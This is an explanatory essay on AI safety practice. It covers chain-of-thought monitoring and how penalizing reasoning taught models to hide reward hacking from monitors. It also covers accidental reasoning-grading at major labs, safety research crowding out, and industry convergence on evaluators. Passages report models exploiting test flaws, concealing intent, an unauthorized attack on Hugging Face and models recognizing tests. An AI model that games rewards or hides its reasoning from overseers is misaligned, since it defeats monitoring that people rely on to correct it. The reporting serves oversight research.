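The usual training also helps, because in RLVR the reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing directly pushes the reasoning steps to look harmless. Models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test. A developer can have a second model flag passages like that, and people can read the steps after something goes wrong. In July 2026 several OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without authorization. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators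 could piece together what had happened.

### Two tests of penalizing the steps

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it whenever such a monitor flagged its reasoning. They reported in March 2025 that the model kept cheating but learned to leave its intent out of what it wrote. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* cites this finding as the reason for the company's policy against grading reasoning directly.

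Google got a similar result by accident. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking | Down 61% |
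| Solution features associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The last figure shows why the penalty hadn't worked, although the first figure alone would suggest it had. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them without mentioning it. If the 26 percent rise in telltale features reflects a similar rise in shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while a monitor searching for suspicious words found less and less. About 80 shortcuts would still have been mentioned, compared with 89 at the start, so the remaining mentions were probably shorter or less explicit.

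In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty likely caused the decline. One small run proves little alone, but the result is consistent with an experiment at another company that deliberately tested the effect. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

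### The July 2025 position paper

Between the two results, researchers from competing companies took a common position in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and of outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Baker was one of three senior authors. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two well-known deep learning researchers, endorsed the paper, as did John Schulman and Samuel Bowman. The authors signed as individuals and did not commit their employers.

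They asked developers for three things:

1. Develop tests of monitorability, meaning how well someone can detect misbehavior by reading a model's reasoning.
2. Publish the results in system cards, with the methods and their limitations, for as long as the tests are useful.
3. Take the scores into account when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

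Korbak and colleagues did not recommend a ban on penalizing reasoning. They listed direct training on the reasoning steps as one of several threats to monitorability, but thought that some forms of it might make models reason more safely. They wrote that a developer might justifiably accept a small loss of monitorability if such training greatly improved a model's behavior. They also warned that firm commitments to protect reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. The rule that companies later adopted is simpler and stricter than the paper's advice.

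They made no recommendation on whether to show users the model's written reasoning. More readers would catch more problems, but a company embarrassed by what its model wrote would be under pressure to train the model to write reasoning that looks respectable.

### Promises and breaches

OpenAI has made the clearest commitment, promising not to apply optimization pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Korbak, Carroll and Baker restated this promise in March 2026, when the company released GPT-5.4 Thinking. They also said OpenAI's system cards would start reporting how well a model can control its own reasoning when told to, alongside the monitorability scores. OpenAI has since released some of its monitorability tests for others to use, but not those that rely on private data. These steps go a good way toward meeting the paper's first two requests.

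Anthropic's priorities were less clear at first. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* attributes an early exposure, in Claude Opus 4, to confusion about whether the company wanted to avoid training on reasoning at all. Anthropic reported the later cases as technical errors, which suggests that by then it did want to avoid this. In all of these cases, whatever computed the reward had access to the reasoning.

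| Company | Models | Training attempts affected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (first error) | Under 0.01%, mostly near the end |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking | At most about 1.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 to 5.4 Instant, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini | Some, also by accident |

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thinks the larger Anthropic error would have been easy to find. It affected 8 percent of attempts, so a check of 100 random attempts would miss it only about once in 4,000 tries (0.92¹⁰⁰), if the checker knew to look for it. The first error, which affected 0.01 percent, was much harder to spot, since the same check would catch it only about 1 percent of the time. Redwood estimated that a fairly reliable safeguard would have taken one person a couple of weeks to build. It also noted that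 Anthropic relied little on written reasoning to argue that its models were safe, and so had not made protecting that reasoning a top priority.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for seemingly not letting its models' written reasoning affect their rewards in training. OpenAI then built an automated system to check, and found that the reasoning had affected the rewards of some models. These included GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model with a published score for controlling its own reasoning.

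OpenAI found no clear damage. Its graders gave similar rewards whether or not they could see the reasoning, and monitorability scores stayed fairly steady. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that this evidence removes about 80 percent of the concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The rest of the concern is about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had written about a goal of gaining power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, or 15 in a million overall, and the grader had marked it down only then. The model could have learned to leave such goals out of its reasoning while its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood thinks OpenAI's training runs may be so large that even this fraction exceeds the training in almost all published research on the question. It considered damage of this general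 kind plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3 percent.

Google's model and OpenAI's probably differed because the pressure was stronger in Google's run. Google's penalty targeted the same behavior that appeared in the model's reasoning, whereas the reasoning visible to OpenAI's graders seems to have had little effect on their scores.

### Compared with the older defaults

Companies that adopted safety frameworks or the assistant persona had little comparative evidence to go on, but a company deciding whether to leave written reasoning unpenalized could read an experiment, an explanation of the mechanism and a list of exceptions. This evidence was available to other companies, though it may not have been what persuaded OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the company has worked to preserve monitoring since its first reasoning models.

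Personal ties probably helped too. Baker and Pachocki signed the position paper, as did Anca Dragan, who co-wrote Google's account of its accidental penalty. The position paper's first author, Tomek Korbak, was at the UK AI Security Institute at the time and later joined OpenAI. The norm could have spread through this circle even on weaker evidence, as norms often do within a profession. Google's run is evidence that imitation isn't the whole explanation, because the company tested the reason for the rule on its own model.

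The norm is also easy to adopt, since a developer mainly has to leave penalties on written reasoning out of the reward and check that they stay out. It is just as easy to abandon, and a company can do so without asking its customers or competitors, so the norm has not hardened the way the message format has. Restoring monitorability after losing it could be harder, because a model's habit of leaving things out of its reasoning may pass to new models through distillation even after the developer corrects the original error.

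### Reasons the norm might stop working

Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what produced an answer. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen it. Anthropic found that when a model followed the hint, its reasoning could fail to mention it. But a model hardly needs written reasoning to follow a hint, so the experiment is better evidence about casual omissions than about long plans. An attack that takes many steps would be harder to leave out of the text, although some dangerous actions may need little reasoning.

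Training can also affect written reasoning without grading it. The same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good can make the reasoning look good too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into text than OpenAI's do, largely because of this kind of indirect pressure rather than the accidents. Training a model to imitate examples can also affect its reasoning. OpenAI's deliberative alignment starts by training a model to reproduce approved examples of reasoning about safety rules, which a ban on grading reasoning in reinforcement learning would still allow. One reader of Redwood's review worried that imitating examples of any kind might teach a model that its reasoning should look nice.

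Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that the reward for finishing a task can itself distort a model's reasoning. Suppose finishing earns 1 point. A model that follows the safety rules finishes 40 percent of the time, and one that breaks them always finishes. A monitor catches 10 percent of violations, and each caught violation loses 3 points. Breaking the rules then earns 0.7 points on average, and following them earns 0.4. Reasoning that excuses the violation leads to more reward, so training can favor it even though nobody grades the reasoning. A monitor reading that reasoning would then find a sincere-looking justification instead of an admission of the violation. The analysis is theoretical, and how often this happens in practice is unknown.

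Models may also get better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reasoning models almost universally failed OpenAI's test of this ability, which the company found encouraging. But Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, better than any later model, and that nobody knew when the model was released because the test did not yet exist.

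Redwood therefore thinks it would be a mistake for campaigners and company staff to focus too much on keeping reasoning out of the reward, since a company could follow that rule perfectly and still lose what the rule was meant to protect.

A model's design could have the same effect. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth. The model repeats some of its internal computation before writing the next word, so it can think further without taking notes. In the simplified picture above, a model that could do 20 steps at a time instead of 10 would need four notes instead of nine. The technique also saves computing power, which gives other companies a commercial reason to copy it.

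Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 could not do much in a single step, so Astra probably still has to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. Several critics accepted that Astra's own reasoning might remain readable, but feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

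The position paper suggested only that a developer consider whether to proceed with a design whose reasoning people could not monitor, and explain its decision in the system card. In a little over a year, some people in the field had come to treat this recommendation to weigh the risk as a prohibition. But the companies' own promises are about training, so they would permit a design whose reasoning happens mostly outside the text.

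Regular measurement could reveal such a loss whatever caused it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an inexpensive method in which any capable language model rates how legible and complete the written reasoning is. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers following the Code of Practice would report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. Regulators may therefore learn of a decline before the public does.

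## Whether commercially useful alignment work crowds out other safety research

A developer gives up little by not penalizing a model's written reasoning, but other safety research needs staff and computing power that the company could use to improve its products. Some critics think commercially useful alignment work, above all preference training, has taken people and resources from other safety research.

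### Growing faster is not crowding out

Companies fund alignment work that improves their products. According to the crowding-out argument, safety research that doesn't improve products therefore gets fewer people, less computing power and less prestige than it otherwise would. This claim is easily confused with a weaker one, that commercially useful work grows faster.

Suppose ten researchers work on preference training and ten on mathematical theories of agency. Five years later, there are 100 of the first and 12 of the second. The theorists' share has fallen from 50 to 11 percent, although there are two more of them. Whether preference training crowded them out depends on how many there would have been without its growth. If there would have been 30, the growth reduced their number by 18, but if there would have been only 5, because the growth brought money and students into safety research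 generally, it added 7. Nobody can observe how many there would have been, so counts of papers or people alone don't show whether crowding out occurred.

### What three companies published

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers by topic and judged how far each topic would make a company's products more useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the papers between January 2022 and July 2024.

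| Topic | Papers | Expected help to products |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Large, and often quick |
| Interpretability (what a model's internal numbers represent) | 19 | Indirect |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Some |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Might make products less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Large |
| Safety by design (safer foundations than today's methods) | 2 | Unlikely soon |
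| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Little |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Growing |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Little |

The top and bottom of the table fit the idea that companies publish commercially useful research. Interpretability and honesty fit less well. Interpretability ranked second, mostly because of Anthropic, even though its payoff is only indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's focus on it may reflect the company's values and history. Honesty has a large payoff but only three papers. Companies may be keeping some of that work to themselves, since publishing a method that improves products helps competitors.

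The count can also show zero papers on a topic that a company has researched. DeepMind had published research on cooperation between AI systems, but the search missed it because of its titles, first authors or where it appeared. The count starts in 2022, when OpenAI was already training models on human preferences, so it can't show whether that training led to less research on any topic.

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to work on model organisms, interactions between AI systems, or safety by design. They acknowledged that this might be too pessimistic about Anthropic, and it was in the case of model organisms. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report relies partly on deliberate attempts to train misaligned models. Such research can become useful to a company even if it doesn't improve a product, because the company needs evidence that its models are safe enough to release.

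### Newer counts

A later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), includes universities and covers January 2020 to March 2025. Safety and reliability papers made up 20 percent of the companies' research on generative AI (255 of 1,272 papers) and 14 percent of the universities' (438 of 3,140). The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, and their output on both was accelerating. They gave low priority to risks that appear after release and published notably little on the safety of agents.

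Commercial usefulness does not explain the gap in research on agents well, since a safer agent should be easier to sell. It may explain the neglect of risks that appear after release a little better, but fear of embarrassment seems at least as likely a motive. A company that studies the harm its own product does may have to publish bad news about it.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) classified 69,290 papers from the main AI conferences and found that AI safety grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 percent) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 percent). It defines safety narrowly, based on AI companies' own safety frameworks. AI ethics, a neighboring field that covers harms such as discrimination and surveillance, held steady at 5 to 7 percent of papers. Because the conferences grew about threefold, the number of ethics papers probably at least doubled. This is partial evidence against crowding out, though ethics might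 have grown faster if safety had been less fashionable.

*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition of safety and finds about 600 papers in 2022 (9 percent) and more than 2,000 in 2025 (about 12 percent). Neither study separates safety research that helps products from research that doesn't. A small specialty could disappear without visibly changing either total.

### Safety scores that rise with general ability

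Commercial work could also displace other research by being labeled safety research. If ordinary product improvement counts as safety, a company can report a lot of safety progress while doing little beyond what it would have done anyway.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how much common safety benchmarks measure besides general ability. They combined each chat model's scores on twelve ability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one ability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in those scores. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation. It is 100 percent if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100 percent if one reverses the other. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, it is 90 percent.

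A higher score on these tests always means a safer model:

| Test | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| QuALITY (understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models) | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench (quality of conversation) | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (which answer visitors prefer) | 62.1% |
| Calibration error (whether confidence matches accuracy) | 20.1% |
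| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. So MT-Bench, which Ren and colleagues treat as an alignment benchmark, correlated more strongly with general ability than the ability tests typically did with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks had this problem. A developer could improve its scores on them by training a bigger model and then describe the improvement as progress on safety.

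The correlations compare different models, so a technique that makes one particular model more truthful may still be a real advance. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often failed to hold the model constant, although that is the convention. The negative correlations are more useful for deciding what to work on. Among these models, which date from 2024 or earlier, the more capable ones were more sycophantic and had more dangerous knowledge, so developers could not expect scale alone to fix either problem.

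Labeling work as safety research could hide the fact that people had left another field to do it, though none of this shows that anyone did. For example, a company might reserve 100 places for safety researchers and have 70 of them work on making its assistant follow instructions. If the product teams would have hired those 70 anyway, counting them as safety staff uses up 70 places that could have gone to other research. But if the company created those 70 places only because it expected a commercial return, they didn't displace any other researchers.

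### Ngo's argument

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind from 2018 to 2020 and joined OpenAI in 2021, thinks this blurring has made "alignment research" useless as a rallying cry. His August 2026 essay, *What just happened?*, argues that safety-minded researchers at the three leading companies did much of the work that made AI more powerful, and justified it to themselves as alignment. He saw some of this firsthand and includes himself in the criticism. He isn't a neutral judge of which work deserved more support, because he now works on agent foundations, the mathematical study of concepts such as agency, and hopes to persuade talented people to do more foundational research.

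One of Ngo's main examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that taught a language model to browse the web. Ngo remembers John Schulman arguing that it counted as alignment work because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. Ngo understands that ChatGPT then inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web".

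Ngo tells similar stories about the other two companies. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he helped start Gopher, its first large language model, in 2020 and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. In its first paper, the one with 14 made-up conversations, Anthropic set out to align a general assistant when such assistants barely existed, so in Ngo's reading it had to invent the thing it wanted to align.

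Ngo's most direct evidence of crowding out is that, in his view, the work meant to follow RLHF more or less never came. Early supporters presented RLHF as a step toward scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on the problem, and says that neither went very far. Similarly, Delaney and colleagues had expected that, within research on human feedback, companies would favor methods that were ready to use over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

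Ngo also attacks the overhang argument, which some safety researchers used to defend making AI more capable sooner. According to this argument, discovering a powerful training method early makes later progress more gradual and leaves more time to react. Suppose available computing power is 1 unit in year 0 and doubles every year. Researchers who discover the method in year 4 would have 16 units to use it with. If they didn't discover it until year 7, they would have 128, and AI could improve much more suddenly.

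Ngo objects that people used this reasoning to justify speeding up whichever input they wanted, assuming that some other input would stay scarce. They used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, until little remained that could hold AI back. He remembers OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, making the argument too. He was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware that was supposed to be limited.

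### Checking his facts

Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size, but he wrongly adds that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. InstructGPT's 73 percent win rate over the supervised baseline is a fairer figure and supports the same point, though less strongly. Ngo also states as fact that Microsoft's Sydney was not trained with RLHF, which is likely but unconfirmed.

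The evidence for the link between WebGPT and ChatGPT is Ngo's understanding and the word of an unnamed colleague. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it called the model a sibling of InstructGPT and said it had used the same methods, with small differences in how it collected data. The accounts could both be true, since Ngo's concerns the code and OpenAI's concerns the training. A former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team supports Ngo's account of the honesty rationale, recalling in a reply that he had argued against that rationale at the time.

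Ngo withdrew one accusation. He had criticized Dario Amodei, who led the work at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, for being unwilling to hold back a paper on how models improve with scale. Readers replied that OpenAI had kept the paper unpublished for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed releasing it.

People who cared about safety did a large share of the work on RLHF and early chatbots, as Christiano and Habryka both accepted in their exchange. Ngo's charge that these people were rationalizing depends on what they were thinking, which is much harder to establish.

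### What his critics answered

In a reply to *What just happened?*, Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defends studying RLHF before anything more ambitious. He argues that if debate seemed to work, researchers would need to compare it with a simpler, well-understood method to tell whether the debate itself was responsible or only the human judgments it used. He agrees that alignment work has sped up commercial AI, but thinks some of this is unavoidable because many of the most obvious faults in AI products are alignment faults.

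Marks wants Ngo to count the benefits as well. Current models could do a lot of damage and mostly don't, and they reason in text that people can monitor. Marks thinks safety work so far has improved matters in several ways. Ngo answers that nobody can reliably compare today's situation with a world without that work. That warning is fair, but it applies to his own side too, because without some such comparison nobody can show that commercial alignment work harmed other research.

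Two other remarks by Marks support the critics. He says that researchers who don't care mainly about safety could often take over production-facing alignment work, which suggests that some of the safety researchers doing it could work on something else. He still thinks many of them should spend time on it, partly to learn how real systems behave. He also says he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his team's work makes models more valuable and he would have to argue with colleagues about releasing it. If this is common, counts of published papers understate how much company safety research serves products.

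A defender of the overhang argument replied that Ngo had misstated it. The argument was that even if early work brings advanced AI closer, progress at any given level of ability would be slower, because less hardware would exist when AI reached that level. This version is better, but the defender admits that it weakens if impressive early models attract more investment in hardware, as ChatGPT did. Marks, who otherwise defends much of the early work, also thinks the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

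A reader pointed out to Ngo that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment, had praised OpenAI's 2020 work applying RLHF to summaries, particularly for measuring how the method failed when pushed too far. Ngo said this moved him a little toward thinking that the RLHF research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

### What company money paid for

The best argument against crowding out is that commercially useful work pays for other safety research. A company with a popular assistant can afford an interpretability team that a charity could not, and the team can study the company's latest models. AI companies already do several kinds of research with no obvious payoff in sales. Interpretability accounted for almost a quarter of the papers that Delaney and colleagues counted, and even Ngo praises Anthropic's early work on it. The same companies have since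 put more effort into studying deception, blackmail and sabotage by their own models. In 2025 Anthropic began a research program on model welfare, which covers whether AI systems might have interests that matter morally.

Products also produce evidence that a laboratory might miss, such as the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update.

Groups that stayed away from commercial work had a harder time, at least for a while. In early 2023, Jan Kulveit's group in Prague, which studies the alignment of complex systems, discussed several ways to get more out of language models. Members decided not to write them up because the ideas would advance AI capabilities, and continued working on theory. In his reply to Ngo, Kulveit says the group then struggled to keep people and raise money. He thinks it would probably have grown faster and made its members more famous if it had pursued those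 ideas. Its funding has increased since the start of 2026, and it is now growing reasonably fast.

This example illustrates the incentive well, but it is weak evidence of crowding out. The group struggled because it turned down an attractive topic, and Kulveit doesn't say that its would-be funders gave the money to commercial alignment research instead.

Commenters disagreed about whether a background at a large AI company brings prestige. One thought that people with such a background get far more invitations to speak than equally able theorists. Another, who organizes events for the field, said that in his circle it counts against them. Both may be right, since they may know different people.

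### A field that did shrink

Agent foundations is the clearest candidate for a field that lost ground while preference training grew. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had been one of the field's main supporters, moved away from it. According to a statement that Delaney and colleagues quote, MIRI had grown more pessimistic about the research producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

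MIRI's reason allows for an indirect kind of crowding out. Suppose a theory of agency needs 15 years of work, and advanced AI would otherwise arrive in 18. If commercially useful alignment research makes advanced AI arrive in 12 years instead, the theorists run out of time even if their budget hasn't been cut. MIRI did not say that companies had hired away its researchers or that donors preferred RLHF, which would have been more direct forms of crowding out.

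The commenter Raemon made a related point in reply to Ngo, arguing that companies will eventually work on problems that visibly spoil their products. Solving those problems early therefore mainly hastens the next model, which leaves less time for research on obscure problems. Another commenter objected that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to fix without being alarming enough to make the world slow down, so work that makes dangers easier to see can still gain time. Which effect is larger depends on how much alignment work accelerated AI, and people who were there still disagree about that.

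Safety by design also has other sources of funding. Delaney and colleagues note that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government agency, committed £59 million to a program on AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. If companies had drawn away everyone able to do such work, the program would have difficulty spending the money, so it would be useful to know how easily it hires researchers.

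### Data that could test the claim

A better test would compare safety research topics at companies and universities before and after ChatGPT made preference training commercially important. Suppose topics without a product use fell from 30 to 10 percent of safety papers at companies, but only from 30 to 25 percent at universities. The extra 15-point fall at companies would suggest commercial pressure, and might understate it because companies also recruit from universities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers both kinds of institution from 2020 onward and sorts company research into eight categories, so the papers it analyzes would be a reasonable place to start. Researchers would still have to separate more from less commercially useful work within alignment, where most of the dispute lies.

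Staffing and computing records would be better still, but companies rarely publish them. These records would also help explain why companies have been slow to adopt safety training during pretraining.

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He continued similar research at Anthropic, so the field did not lose him. His complaint is direct evidence that long-term safety research lost out on computing power inside a company. It doesn't show that RLHF or other commercially useful alignment work took the missing share, because OpenAI was also using computing power to run ChatGPT and train larger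 models.

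## Why AI developers come to resemble one another

When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he took up similar research for a competitor. Sociologists would expect moves like his to make the two companies more alike. In their 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell predicted that organizations conform more when they are unsure which methods work, when they depend on the same outsiders for resources, and when their staff share a professional background. AI developers meet all three conditions, so their practices offer a rough test of each prediction.

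### Uncertainty and imitation

Safety frameworks fit the first prediction well. In 2023 nobody could show that a capability threshold would prevent a disaster, and companies that wrote policies after that borrowed the structure and criteria of earlier ones, occasionally copying most of a sentence. The assistant persona also fits, because developers had little evidence comparing an assistant with other ways of using a language model, and ChatGPT's popularity was the most visible guide.

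Uncertainty about what works doesn't explain why many developers closely copied OpenAI's interface, including its message format. They copied it so that customers could switch to their models without rewriting software. Uncertainty is also an awkward explanation for shared post-training recipes, because developers can test a recipe on their own models. They still often follow whichever laboratory is ahead, which is partly sensible because a leader's published scores are evidence about its method.

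Uncertainty also can't explain why some companies left out the conditions for halting development, because a company that didn't know how to manage severe risks could have copied Anthropic's whole policy.

### Dependence on customers and governments

Companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more, which gives some support to the second prediction. The influence of investors is harder to judge. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, as Microsoft has in OpenAI, but their contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these investors asked for a particular safety practice.

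Governments have tried both informal pressure and law. Several companies that signed the Seoul pledge had no published framework in METR's count. California's law has penalties, so it should produce fuller compliance.

A newer agreement tests informal pressure again. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed it at the White House on September 29, 2026. It has four layers:

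1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling the signatories to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

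The second layer resembles internal audit, which most companies' frameworks had neglected. If the signatories now set up such teams, informal pressure will have led them to adopt a practice they had not picked up by copying one another.

### People who carry practices with them

The third prediction is about training and careers. Several of the people behind the industry's shared practices have worked for more than one of the organizations that adopted them:

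| Person | Employers, in order | Related work |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI, Anthropic | RLHF, then Anthropic's safety policies |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | RLHF, supervising stronger models |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, DeepMind | RLHF, including DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then the center whose testing team became METR | RLHF, then safety frameworks |
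| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI | Readable reasoning |

Staff moves between developers probably mattered most for RLHF before 2023. Anthropic and DeepMind both trained chatbots with it when little code or data was public, and both had people who had worked on it at OpenAI. Meta could later start from published papers and Anthropic's data. So a new method may spread first through people who change employers and later through documents.

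Research on other industries has produced similar findings. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes a study of a bank that tended to copy practices from prestigious companies and from companies from which it had recruited executives. The study tracked the bank's attempts to learn from others. Nobody has published an equivalent record for an AI company, and it is easy to remember the hires that fit the theory. In a clear counterexample, Anthropic was slow to publish on safety training during pretraining, even though two of its researchers had co-written the 2023 paper.

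Staff can also share norms without changing jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's view that such tests work better when organizations share information, because no single team can think of every useful scenario. In July 2026, employees of several companies signed a statement asking for ways to pace automated AI development. A copy of the list, posted by akrolsmir (2026) as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The statement suggests a norm shared across companies, though some signatories may not expect their employers to welcome it.

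### Shared advisers

Two companies can become alike without copying each other if they take the same advice. The best example is METR, which has shaped the design of safety frameworks, reviewed risk reports and assessed four companies in a single study.

OpenAI used several of these advisers at once. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes as outside testers. It also said it had given testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

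The Frontier Model Forum works differently because its members are the companies themselves. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded it in July 2023. Its advice on which dangers a framework should cover closely resembles OpenAI's and Meta's own criteria, so the advice may reflect members' existing practices as much as it changes them. Either way, a company that joins later will find criteria already written.

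Shared advisers save work and make companies easier to compare. But if METR overlooks a danger, several companies' policies may omit it, and so may the reviews of those policies.

### Embedded evaluators

The newest shared practice is embedding, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with some of the access its own researchers have. The usual alternative was to test a nearly finished model shortly before release.

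Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a good argument for the change. It points out that late testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. Outsiders who see only the model can't check the company's monitoring. A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Other researchers had made some of these points well before 2026.

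Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, announced employee-like access for METR. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Judging by the dates alone, OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic within about a month.

Amodei had already committed Anthropic to stronger outside assessment in a September essay. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded on September 12 by promising the same. Ten days later OpenAI said it would let outsiders assess models during training, but it named no partners and set no terms of access (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI had therefore announced its plan in outline more than three weeks before Anthropic named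 METR.

The two companies also had reasons to act at the same time. The Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field, and the White House accord called for both to have an outside auditor or evaluator. Both already worked with METR. OpenAI had given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, so embedding extended an existing practice.

A short gap is weak evidence of copying if a common cause is about as likely to produce one. Suppose the two explanations seem equally likely at first, and a gap this short would occur 60 percent of the time with copying and 50 percent of the time with a common cause. The gap then raises the probability of copying only from 50 to about 55 percent (0.6 ÷ 1.1).

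Altman's promise is better evidence than the dates. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the promise came after both the attack and Anthropic's plan. It also used the phrase "employee-like access", which Anthropic uses too, so it was probably a response to a rival. The program itself looks less like a copy, because OpenAI presents it as fulfilling the accord and its terms are different.

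Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI divided the work into narrower assignments:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months to study whether models try to subvert their developers.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's alignment tests.
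- METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
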